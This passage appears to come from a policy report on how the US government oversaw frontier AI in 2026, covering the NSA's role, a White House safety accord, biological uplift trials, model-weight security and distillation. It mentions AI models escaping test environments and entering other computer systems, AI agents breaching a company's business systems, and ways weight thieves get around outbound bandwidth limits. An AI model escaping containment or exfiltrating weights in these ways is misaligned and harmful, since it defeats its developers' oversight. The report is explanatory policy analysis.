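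Later that month Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, said, "We want access to all the models." DiMolfetta lists several meanings more ordinary than a demand to inspect everything. The agency might use a model through a company's service, run a version inside a government system, or use one to test the security of classified networks, all of which a customer would do. Kosiba's remarks didn't establish that companies had begun submitting unreleased models, and the NSA may have been gaining more as a user of frontier AI than as its examiner.

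The framework was still unpublished in mid-October. At that time, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed things the public didn't know, including which models the framework covered and who was allowed to read it.

### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

During the summer, several companies disclosed that their models had escaped test environments or entered other people's computer systems. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in September that new models needed more time for evaluation and proposed a coordinated slowdown. Altman and Elon Musk supported the idea. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, rejected it, saying, "I don't think any American should think that that's a good strategy."

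On 29 September Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the text fills one page, with a second for signatures, and calls for four layers of control:

- controls inside the company that monitor a model's abilities and behavior during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks
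- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

None of these layers requires a company to show anything to a government agency. The accord says that laws or regulations might eventually make sense but creates none. Trump called it "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety. The accord belongs at level 0 for government control, because the companies run the checks and nobody can penalize them for stopping. The secret framework remained in place alongside the accord.

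Five days later Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, the coordinating group that Clayton leads. Its members include Vice President Vance, the Defense Secretary and the Treasury Secretary, and it answers to Trump and his chief of staff, according to *Trump launches Super Intelligence Force with Jay Clayton as AI czar* (Riley, 2026). Sacks and former Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice advise it from outside the government. Under its charter, the group is to plan responses to AI-enabled threats while "preventing overregulation and regulatory capture".

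Clayton now leads broad discussions of domestic technology and economic policy, as DiMolfetta (2026) notes in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*. This is an unusual job for an intelligence director. Trump said the Force would consult consumers, religious organizations and public interest groups, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). So far the Force only plans and coordinates.

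The Force has 120 days from 4 October, until about 1 February 2027, to report on the technology's risks and opportunities and on how the government handles the disclosure of security breaches. Recommendations will follow on how agencies can respond better under the powers they already hold. Because the Force isn't asking Congress for new powers, it will probably rely on the sort of instrument Commerce used in June.

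### Whether this amounts to licensing

Critics say the administration has created a licensing system without admitting it. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, makes the fullest version of this argument. It concedes that no single step created such a system, but argues that the ban on Anthropic's models showed every other developer what could happen to a company that displeased the government. OpenAI then accepted a limited release and waited for approval. On this view, a government request backed by such an example is not really voluntary. The group also fears that a president could abuse the system by secretly favoring one company or giving one political party early access to a powerful model before an election.

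The administration denies that it licenses anything. Its strongest evidence is the June order, which explicitly rules out a mandatory scheme. At the August conference, Cairncross argued that regulation would strangle the industry and be obsolete within 48 hours. He called for a flexible structure for the government and companies to share information and respond quickly to problems. A White House spokesman described the Anthropic ban as part of an effort to balance innovation with national security.

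The Center for American Progress overstates the conflict when it calls the Anthropic ban a stark contradiction of the order. The order's denial of licensing applies only to its section on frontier models, and a later clause preserves departments' existing legal powers, so the order did not rule out Commerce's use of export controls. Still, a developer that took the word "voluntary" at face value would have had good reason to feel misled.

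"De facto licensing" fits the four weeks from 12 June to 8 July, when two of the leading companies needed the government's agreement before the public could use their newest models. It is harder to judge whether the term fits the months since, because the rules are secret and outsiders cannot see when a company quietly agrees to a delay. The critics would be wrong if a developer released a covered model against the government's wishes and suffered no consequences. That would be the clearest test, but companies with billions of dollars at stake have little reason to try it.

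The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* offers an interpretation between these two. The order rejects licensing but creates a benchmark for deciding when a model is dangerous, which any compulsory system would need. A future president or Congress could use that benchmark to make oversight compulsory.

### The steps on the scale of control

| Date in 2026 | Step | Level | Who held the power |
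|---|---|---|---|
| 2 June | Executive Order 14409 | 1 | Shared by the Treasury, the civilian cyber agency and the NSA, whose director decides which models count |
| 12 June | Ban on foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 2 | Commerce, a civilian department |
| 26 June | Mythos 5 returns for approved organizations | 2 | Commerce |
| 26 June | OpenAI limits GPT-5.6 | 2 | Unclear |
| 30 June | End of the controls on Anthropic | Back to 1 for Anthropic | Commerce |
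| 8 July | Approval for a broad launch of GPT-5.6 | Back to 1 for OpenAI | Unclear |
| Early August | Secret framework | 1, or 2 if the critics are right | Probably shared, as in the June order |
| 29 September | Accord | 0 | The companies |
| 4 October | Super Intelligence Force | No change yet | The intelligence director leads and answers to the White House |

Control rose to level 2 within ten days of the order and, as far as the public record shows, fell back within a month. A civilian department took the most forceful step, but the security agencies gained powers that may last longer. The NSA director has a say over which models count, and Clayton leads the task force.

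Of the forecasts from 2024 and 2025, Cheng and Katzke's comes closest to what happened. They expected the government to use whatever powers were practical, and Commerce did so when it applied export controls to a service that runs on American computers. They also expected the government to add powers as worry grew. Worry did grow over the summer, but the next public step was an accord that left safety to the companies. A few months of one presidency are too little evidence to tell whether that was a pause or a change of direction, and the secret framework may contain more than the administration has admitted.

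Sacks, who reportedly helped cut the testing period from 90 days to 30, closely resembles the industry advisers who restrain the president in *AI 2027*. Aschenbrenner expects rivalry with China to push the government into taking control. His forecast runs to 2028, so these events can't refute it, but they complicate that assumption, which is one of its main ones. In 2026 Trump cited the lead over China as a reason to weaken the testing order, and Clayton rejected a slowdown partly because "the risk of not being first is high". Fear of a rival can keep a government from interfering as long as officials believe private companies are winning the race.

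## Biological and chemical weapons uplift

None of the US government's steps between June and October 2026 seems to have followed a finding about biology or chemistry, and the June order's secret benchmark covers only cyber abilities. The forecasters expected biological and chemical weapons to matter more. Aschenbrenner predicts frightening demonstrations, including a model that helps novices make biological weapons, and Cheng and Katzke imagine the government taking over a company whose AI makes lethal viruses easy to design. Both scenarios depend on uplift, which no public study has yet shown for a whole weapon.

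### How testers measure uplift

The cheapest method is a written test. The Virology Capabilities Test, for example, consists of questions about problems that come up in laboratory work on viruses. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) notes that the leading model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on it. Such a score measures what the model knows, but a model can score very well and still provide little uplift, because a novice may not know what to ask or may fail to notice a wrong answer.

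In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get dangerous or difficult work out of a model, and graders judge the results. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's account of one such exercise with its newest model, Mythos 5.2. Sixteen people worked on a problem about viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 worked on one about rare-earth metals. In each group, at least 13 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with an earlier model. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model tended to overrate how new its ideas were.

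In a randomized trial, researchers assign some novices to use a model and others to use only the internet, then compare how they do. This comparison is more reliable than asking people to guess how they would have done without a model.

### Trials on a screen and in a laboratory

The largest published effect comes from computer-based tasks. Zhang and colleagues gave 57 novices eight sets of biology problems, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. The novices were 4.16 times as accurate with AI models as with the internet alone (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four tests that experts had also taken, novices with models outscored experts who had only the internet.

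Models working alone often did even better than the novices using them. Some of the measured uplift may therefore come from novices passing on the model's answers, which is much less useful when they have to do the work by hand.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested that manual work with 153 novices in a real laboratory over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They randomly gave 77 of the novices leading models as well as the internet, and gave the other 76 only the internet. The novices received safety training but no instruction in laboratory methods. They had to work out how to do five tasks that together imitate making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless stand-in.

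Four of the novices with models (5.2%) and five of those with only the internet (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, so the novices with models did slightly worse, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. If the true success rate with only the internet was 6.6%, that interval corresponds to a success rate with models of between about 1.6% (one person in 77) and about 17% (13 in 77). Both no effect (a ratio of 1) and a doubling lie well inside the interval.

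The range is so wide because only nine people finished. If two more people in the model group had succeeded, the ratio would have been 1.18, suggesting a small benefit. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. Given the internet group's actual rate of 6.6%, they calculated that the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would mean a rise to about 12%.

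More detailed measures suggest that the models helped somewhat. In keeping cells alive and growing, 69% succeeded with models and 55% without, and a larger share of the model group reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated the effect on a typical task at 1.42 times, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes no effect, but it makes a fourfold gain in the laboratory look unlikely for the models of mid-2025. This trial and the one on a screen used the same generation of models, so newer models can't explain the difference between them. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that models help much more with digital analysis than with physical work.

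*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) disputes the common view that the laboratory result proves that tacit knowledge, the skill that comes only from practice, protects the public. It re-examines the participants' notebooks and conversations for one task in which people first had to choose the right materials. The original analysis counted 56 people in the model group as choosing correctly, but only 29 had used a combination that could have worked, and 12 of those 29 succeeded. The model had often given the others bad advice. The 2026 models no longer make those mistakes.

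The corrected success rate of 41% probably exaggerates how easy the manual work was, since people who chose well may also have been more careful at the bench. Even so, the reanalysis changes what the trial implies about the future, because a shortage of manual skill would fade slowly, whereas the next model would fix bad advice. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) go further in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, arguing that the simplest kinds of misuse need only basic laboratory skills. Nobody has published a laboratory trial as large as the original with 2026 models, so any estimate of how much better a novice would do today is a guess.

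The comparison group matters as much as the number of participants. Before releasing Beam, the AI company Reflection tested whether novices writing a plan to reconstruct a virus that could serve as a weapon got more help from an early version of the model than from Kimi K3, a Chinese model already in circulation. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the trial was small and its result was not statistically significant. Comparing Beam with Kimi K3 is reasonable for a company deciding whether its own release adds danger. But if every developer compares its model with the last one released, each can truthfully report a small increase in danger while the total keeps growing.

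All three trials concern biology. The public evidence on chemical weapons is thinner and rests mostly on expert judgment.

### Thresholds that companies crossed on suspicion

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, lists the safety policies of twelve companies, including the three below. The table gives OpenAI's and Google's thresholds from their 2025 frameworks and Anthropic's thresholds as they stood in 2026.

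| Company | Lower threshold | Higher threshold | First use of stronger safeguards | Evidence at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | CB-1: meaningful help for someone with a basic technical background to make a known weapon | CB-2: replaces the rare experts needed for a new kind of weapon | Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Could not rule out the danger |
| OpenAI | High: meaningful help for a novice to create a known threat | Critical: lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or does the whole job without people | ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | No definitive evidence; a precaution |
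| Google | Enough help for people with low or medium resources to add severe harm | None | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, August 2025 | Early-warning mark reached; a precaution |

None of the three companies had confirmed the danger when it acted. Anthropic based its decision on Opus 4 partly on its own trial, in which the model gave notable uplift to people planning how to acquire a weapon. Zhang and colleagues point out that earlier uplift studies were extremely small, with as few as 8 to 10 people. Taking precautions on such evidence is sensible because the many deaths that a missing filter could allow are far worse than the inconvenience that an unnecessary one causes some biologists.

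Anthropic has since become more definite about the lower threshold, CB-1. In June 2026 it wrote that it would "treat" Mythos 5 as having CB-1 abilities, and in September it judged that Mythos 5.1 had them. It decided that Mythos 5 fell short of the higher threshold, CB-2, but called this a "much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced groups.

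MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* criticizes the CB-2 decision because it may have relied on fewer than ten experts, only three of whom assessed chemical weapons. Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 doesn't reach CB-2, but asks what score would have changed Anthropic's mind and doubts that this method would predict a sudden jump in ability. gentic.news' *Anthropic's CB-2 Gap Shows Biorisk* argues that weak measurement biases companies towards judging a threshold "not crossed", and recommends intermediate warning levels. Google's early-warning mark already works somewhat like an intermediate level.

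The safeguards are mostly filters. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June, it sent questions on some risky topics to a weaker model, according to its *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). The filters also stopped a lot of harmless work. Anthropic cut its biology blocks by about 85% in August, Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, but it still barred work in fields such as virology and toxicology that could serve both medicine and weapons. Researchers who need more access can apply for Mythos, the same model with fewer restrictions, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

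Anthropic may well have been right to cut the blocks, but it made the decision alone. OpenAI can change its rules just as freely, and Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that by August 2026 it was rewriting the framework that contains its thresholds. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* accuses all three leading developers of weakening or working around their own commitments within two years, with no outside standard to stop them. In September, Anthropic described five cases in which scientists had used Claude for worrying biological research. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, notes that the company blocked them voluntarily and that no law would have required it to. All of these measures are at level 0 on the scale of control.

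### What classifying a model would mean

A government that distrusted the companies' filters might try to classify a dangerous model. This could mean keeping secret the test questions, the test results, the model's dangerous answers or its weights.

Ordinary classification covers only information that the US government owns, produces or controls, so a company's own biology research normally falls outside it. Atomic weapons are the exception, because the secrecy category created in 1946 also covers ideas that private people develop themselves. A model's answer about atomic bomb design might therefore be secret as soon as the model produced it, while an equally dangerous answer about a pathogen would not be. No court has decided whether the 1946 category applies to machine-written text.

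Keeping test questions secret has the clearest benefit and the fewest drawbacks. Developers can't train a model on questions they have never seen, and attackers don't get a list of the steps that experts consider hardest. The Energy Department has used this approach for nuclear weapons since 2024. Its National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the US stockpile, tested Anthropic's models in a top-secret setting because the people who could write good questions and judge the answers worked with classified knowledge. It then gave Anthropic a list of warning signs that the company could use without learning the secrets behind them. Together they built a filter that separated worrying nuclear conversations from harmless ones with 96% accuracy in early tests.

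Claude stayed on sale throughout the secret testing, so such testing can coexist with a public product at level 1. Secrecy would add less in biology, where much of the relevant knowledge is already in journals. It would still help, because officials who know why past weapons programs failed could test a model on the steps those programs couldn't complete.

Classifying the results would keep attackers from learning which model is most useful to them and for what. Publishing carries a real risk, which Hong and colleagues had an advisory board weigh before they released their trial. Companies already withhold some findings, as Anthropic does in the public version of its *Risk Report* (2026). But secret results are harder to correct. Outside researchers discovered how often bad advice had misled the novices only because they could study the trial's records. Legislators and the public would also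 have to take an agency's word on whether a model was dangerous.

Governments have tried to restrict dangerous biological findings before, in the 2011–12 dispute over H5N1 bird flu. Two research teams, in the Netherlands and Wisconsin, had altered the virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as stand-ins for people. In December 2011 a US biosecurity advisory board asked the journals *Nature* and *Science* to publish the conclusions without the methods. The board expected that health officials and flu researchers with a good reason would still get the details.

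Nobody found a workable way to decide who those people were. Since 1985, US policy had made classification the main tool for restricting federally funded basic research, and it looked hopeless to classify work that scientists had done in open laboratories, partly abroad. One of the scientists had already described his results at a conference. In March 2012 the board reversed itself, unanimously on one revised paper and by 12 votes to 6 on the other, and both papers were published in full by June. The Dutch government required the Dutch scientist to apply for an export license before he sent the final paper to *Science*, and it granted the license. Export law was the only tool officials had, as it was with Anthropic's models in June 2026.

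A model's dangerous answers are harder to classify than a paper because they don't exist until somebody asks, and they may be worded differently each time. No editor reviews them before they reach the reader, but the developer can filter every conversation on its own servers, a form of control that the journals and the biosecurity board didn't have in 2012. Classification would mainly add criminal penalties for people who passed the answers on, and would do little to stop a model from producing them.

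Classifying the weights would do much more, because only people with clearances could then run the model, and only on approved machines. It would also end the model as a commercial product, since biologists, hospitals and software companies would lose access and only the government and its contractors could remain customers. This is at least level 3 on the scale of control, and in practice probably level 4 or 5. The government would first need some claim to the weights, through a contract, a purchase or a new law. Classification would achieve little if anyone could already download an equally capable model, which is the problem behind Reflection's choice of Kimi K3 for its comparison.

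### Why biology has not brought in the security agencies

The NSA had a formal role in judging models' hacking abilities within eight weeks of Mythos Preview's announcement, but biological findings have so far led mainly to filters that companies chose to install. The companies take biology as seriously as hacking. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published on the same day as the June order, lists both biological misuse and hacking as threats to national security.

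The evidence on biology is uncertain and slow to arrive. Hong and colleagues finished their laboratory work in August 2025 and published it the following February, after companies had replaced the models tested. A trial like theirs would take longer than the 30 days of government access that the June order provides. But uncertainty can't be the whole explanation, since the Commerce Department blocked two Anthropic models within days of their launch, apparently because of one researcher's report about hacking safeguards.

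A public demonstration probably mattered more. When Mythos Preview found flaws in Firefox, Mozilla could confirm and fix them, and officials could understand the number of repairs without trusting Anthropic. But nobody can responsibly show that a model's recipe for a pathogen works. Officials therefore receive the most alarming results in biology as probabilities, test scores and expert opinions, which other experts then dispute.

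The government also has no biological equivalent of the NSA. In an October 2024 memorandum, President Biden told the NSA to develop classified tests of models' cyber abilities and the Energy Department to do the same for nuclear risks. For biology and chemistry, he only asked several departments to draw up a roadmap together. Expertise is spread across health agencies, the Pentagon, Homeland Security and the national laboratories, none of which has a clear claim to lead.

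Agencies also have no lawful use for the dangerous ability itself. The NSA wants models that can break into foreign computers, but the United States renounced biological weapons in 1969 and finished destroying its declared chemical weapons in 2023. This seems the best explanation for the difference, because it would hold even if the evidence improved. It also fits the aftermath of the anthrax letters, when Congress gave new powers to civilian departments during a war. A convincing uplift result might therefore lead to stricter rules for AI companies without giving defense or intelligence agencies control.

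### A hazard scale for AI models

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a short anonymous proposal published in November, would have NIST, the Energy Department's laboratories and the defense, intelligence and health agencies jointly set hazard levels for AI models and the safeguards each level requires. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. Federal examiners would work inside the leading companies, with full access to their models and facilities, and check the safeguards while the models were still in development.

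This would be level 3, since the government would set binding security rules inside private companies. It only partly resembles national-security control, because civilian agencies would help write the rules. The agencies would also have to publish the hazard levels within six months, whereas the administration's August 2026 framework remained secret. The proposal doesn't say who would decide if the health and intelligence agencies disagreed about a model, and the answer would largely determine who was in control.

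The proposal bases its scale on two existing systems, the Energy Department's hazard categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels for laboratories. The nuclear categories depend largely on how much radioactive material a site holds, which inspectors can measure. Biosafety levels rely more on expert judgment about how dangerous a germ is and what people do with it, so they are the closer match for uplift. Assigning a biosafety level is still easier than rating uplift, because a germ changes much less from one year to the next than a frontier model does.

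Whoever assigned the levels would often face results like those of the 2025 laboratory trial, which are consistent with both no effect and a doubling. The rule for such cases would matter more than the wording of the levels. If examiners had to prove danger before requiring safeguards, few models would reach a high level until someone had misused one. If companies had to prove safety instead, nearly every frontier model would start at a high level, and developers would have a strong reason to pay for larger trials.

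## Theft of model weights

The security argument for state control applies to any model that a foreign government would want, regardless of how much the model helps hackers or novices working with pathogens. Somebody must stop that government from copying the model, and forecasters such as Aschenbrenner think only the state can.

### Why security alone could bring in the state

A model's weights are a file that is far cheaper to steal than to create. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the nonprofit research organization RAND, cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief pays only to run the model, which was estimated to cost half a cent or less per 750 words produced. The thief can also run it without the developer's filters and train it to stop refusing dangerous requests, and the developer can't switch the copy off.

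A file worth that much attracts foreign intelligence services, whose methods few criminals can match. They can place a spy among a company's job applicants, tamper with equipment before it arrives, or stockpile software flaws that nobody else knows about. RAND listed 38 ways to steal weights and judged that eight were probably out of reach for criminal gangs and disgruntled employees but feasible for states. Unlike the NSA, a company can't intercept a foreign agency's messages to learn its plans. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* concludes that AI companies can't handle this threat without the government's tools and authority.

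But a government agency can warn a company about a plot, check its job applicants and test its defenses while the company still makes every decision. Companies' need for this help justifies state control only if they refuse it or if adequate security would make their normal business impossible.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND's scale runs from SL1 to SL5 and measures how strong an attacker a system can withstand. It is separate from the scale of government control used elsewhere in this report.

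| Security level | Attacker it should usually stop | Example of an added measure |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Logs of who opens sensitive files |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights stored only on servers, never on staff computers |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Staff use the weights only through software that makes copying hard |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave |
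| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage cut off from every outside network, with supervision for everyone who enters |

Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it. RAND interviewed 32 experts, who largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed sharply about the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a leading state's top-priority operation. If the second group is right, a government laboratory couldn't protect its weights from such an operation either.

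In 2024 RAND considered Security Level 5 (SL5) "currently not possible" and thought reaching it would probably take help from the national security agencies. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo has since proposed a national effort to get there. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes a design for running models that engineers could build today with proven technology. Because the design requires limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access, it would suit a commercial chatbot badly, and RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

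This conflict between security and sales is the best argument that security leads to state control. A company with millions of customers can't easily put its product in a sealed building, but a government can if it is the only customer.

The most recent detailed estimate of the companies' security levels seems to be *Security* (Thiergart, 2025), a talk by the co-leader of a cross-industry task force on SL5. In May 2025 Thiergart thought most frontier companies were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3. A few might have been starting on SL4, and some were much further behind. This was an informal judgment, because companies don't publish their levels. About fifty specialists who met that July had similar views, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber, and Global Risk* (2026). They thought security at many AI companies was closer to that of a university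 or a startup.

Both assessments are well over a year old, and the companies now have more money and more reason to spend it on security. But they would have needed to improve a lot, because even a complete SL3 system isn't designed to stop a routine operation by a leading state.

### How long a copy takes

The time needed to copy a model depends on its size and the speed of the connection:

copying time in seconds = 8 × size in bytes ÷ bandwidth in bits per second

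A byte contains eight bits, so a model of 2 terabytes, or 2 trillion bytes, is 16 trillion bits. At 1 gigabit (a billion bits) per second, copying it takes 16,000 seconds, or about 4.4 hours. At 10 megabits per second, it takes about 18.5 days.

American companies rarely publish the size of their models, but Chinese companies' figures give a rough guide. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Z.ai built GLM-5.4 on a model with 750 billion parameters, the learned numbers that make up the weights. The company designed its next flagship model with about 3 trillion. Developers commonly store each parameter in one or two bytes.

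| Model | Size | At 1 gigabit per second | At 10 megabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 750 billion parameters, one byte each | 0.75 terabytes | 1.7 hours | 6.9 days |
| Example in the text | 2 terabytes | 4.4 hours | 18.5 days |
| 3 trillion parameters, two bytes each | 6 terabytes | 13.3 hours | 55.6 days |

A limit on outgoing data works because model weights are far larger than text. A connection of 10 megabits per second can carry roughly 200,000 English words every second, enough for many conversations, but stealing a 2-terabyte model over it would take weeks. RAND wants hardware to enforce the limit, since an intruder who controls the software could raise a limit set there. In *AI 2027*, the fictional OpenBrain closes its fast connections after losing Agent-2, so that stealing its 10-terabyte successor would take more than three months, which implies a connection of about 10 megabits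 per second.

RAND's experts argued heatedly about these limits. Some considered them extremely useful and nearly harmless to customers, while others thought they would fail to stop thieves and would badly disrupt legitimate use. The limits could fail in several ways. A thief who finds ten separate connections of 10 megabits per second can take 2 terabytes in less than two days, so the limit has to cover the whole site. A thief can also compress the file. Storing each parameter of the largest model in the table in half a byte would lose some quality but cut the copying time from 55.6 days to about 14. Slowing a theft also helps defenders only if they notice it, and RAND points out that most advanced intrusions last for years before anyone discovers them.

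An insider can avoid the network by copying weights to a portable drive and carrying it out of the building. At a gigabyte per second, copying a 2-terabyte model takes about 33 minutes. Thiergart noted in 2025 that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their laptops, in which case an insider might not need to copy them to a drive. Some of RAND's experts wanted to reduce the number of people with access to the low tens, while others considered such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

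The government's advantage is also clearest against insider threats. A company can check references and require a second person to approve any export of weights, but it can't search intelligence files to find out whether an applicant works for a foreign service.

### Weights, research secrets and distillation

People often use "theft" for three different losses. Someone who steals weights gets a finished model. Someone who steals research secrets learns how to build or improve one but still has to pay for training. A rival who distills a model gets only its answers.

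Research secrets are harder to guard than weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) points out that a valuable idea may fit into a few lines of code, a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen, so limiting outgoing data does not protect it. The paper recommends dividing knowledge so that few people ever see a complete idea, but at the higher security levels this requires isolated buildings, intensive vetting and travel restrictions. Thiergart thinks this separation would slow AI research too much for the companies to stay competitive.

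Distillation requires no break-in, because the company sends the answers the same way it sends every other customer's. If 16 million answers averaged 1,000 words, they would total about 100 gigabytes, which a 10-megabit-per-second connection could carry in less than a day. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) notes that distillation isn't illegal and can't reproduce everything a leading model can do. Distillation can still break a company's terms of service, especially when the customer uses fake accounts.

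News coverage has often blurred these differences. The Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (April 2026) described foreign groups "cracking into" American networks to extract models, but the White House memorandum behind the story was about distillation.

### What has been stolen so far

Nobody has publicly confirmed that a spy, criminal or employee has stolen the weights of a leading closed model. RAND counts at least one irreversible leak, and arguably two, of models that were among the most capable of their time: a Meta model in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in 2024. Meta had already shared its model with outside researchers, so that leak was very different from a foreign agency breaking into a guarded data center.

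The lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence that weights are safe. Several national security specialists told RAND that the great majority of advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Insiders cited by Harris and Harris believed that foreign states were regularly stealing weights, but no company or government has confirmed it.

There is better evidence of leaked research secrets than of stolen weights. The Cipher Brief reports that an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and exposed details about the design of its AI systems, and that prosecutors charged a former Google employee in 2024 with stealing AI trade secrets.

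An arrest in October 2026 may belong in the same category. An OpenAI engineer is accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested* (2026) reported the arrest on 9 October and said OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights. The engineer pleaded not guilty, according to Ifeng (2026). A hidden recorder could capture plans and research ideas but not model weights, which take up several terabytes.

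That same month, researchers at Cathedral, a security startup, said their AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through another firm's software in under 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, according to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026), but said the agents had not reached weights, source code or customers' conversations. The companies disagree about how serious the risk was and whether Cathedral broke the rules for outside security testing. The incident is decent evidence that attackers can enter a leading AI company through a supplier, but it doesn't show how well Anthropic protects its weights.

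Distillation has the most detailed record. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) reported more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000, or about 1% of the total, to DeepSeek, probably the best known of the three Chinese companies.

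The accounts averaged under 700 exchanges each, so many could have looked fairly ordinary. Resellers spread the questions across large networks of accounts, mixed them with other customers' requests and replaced any account that Anthropic closed. Some prompts were requests for Claude to write out the reasoning behind an answer step by step, which is especially useful training material. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

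Outsiders can't check Anthropic's logs, and the company has an interest in the conclusion, since it competes with these developers and supports limits on chip exports to China. But other evidence suggests that distillation is common. OpenAI told a House committee in February that it had seen signs of continuing attempts by DeepSeek, according to Defense One (2026). Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into industry, AsiaOne reported.

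A US official told Reuters that industrial-scale distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work disagreed, crediting engineering, algorithms and data as well.

### What officials did about distillation

On 23 April 2026, two months after Anthropic published its count, the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, issued a memorandum about foreign distillation. He accused groups based mainly in China of running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns to distill U.S. frontier AI systems", as quoted in Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. He promised to share information with American companies, help them develop defenses and "explore" ways to hold the foreign groups accountable. The memorandum was a non-binding policy statement, and the administration announced no sanctions with it, according to The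 Next Web.

Most of what followed was also aimed at China. The day before the memorandum, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had advanced a bill to publicly list companies responsible for such campaigns and let the president freeze their assets. The day after it, the State Department reportedly told American diplomats to warn other governments. In July, Commerce officials raised the matter with Chinese regulators, who defended distillation as a standard technique and made no firm promises. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) noted that by mid-October the government had still not put any Chinese developer on its main trade blacklist over distillation.

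A stronger measure took effect on 19 November, when a Commerce rule began restricting Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in data centers outside China. The rule targets computing power rather than distillation, but distillation also requires computing power to train a model on the collected answers.

The clearest effect inside the United States is the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, which also mentions data center protection. It gives the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA 120 days to form partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" to protect leading AI, and lists distillation among the threats. The agencies may share intelligence, help vet staff, test defenses and offer the kind of technical support that defense contractors get. The partnerships give security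 agencies some access to the companies, but participation is voluntary. This is at most level 1 on the scale of government control.

Sanctions on Chinese developers could still affect American companies indirectly. Just Security warns that cloud providers would have to screen customers and might have to cut some off. The government would then be deciding who may use certain American services, though probably through the Commerce and Treasury departments.

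So far the companies seem to have done more against distillation than the government has. Anthropic now stops all developers who connect their software to its newest models from editing the text around the models' recorded reasoning, because distillers often did this. Some honest customers had to change their software as a result. According to a Reuters report in The Business Times, an anonymous person familiar with the matter said Z.ai missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5 partly because of better safeguards against distillation. That account comes from only one source, but it counts against the view that only the state can protect American models from this kind of copying.

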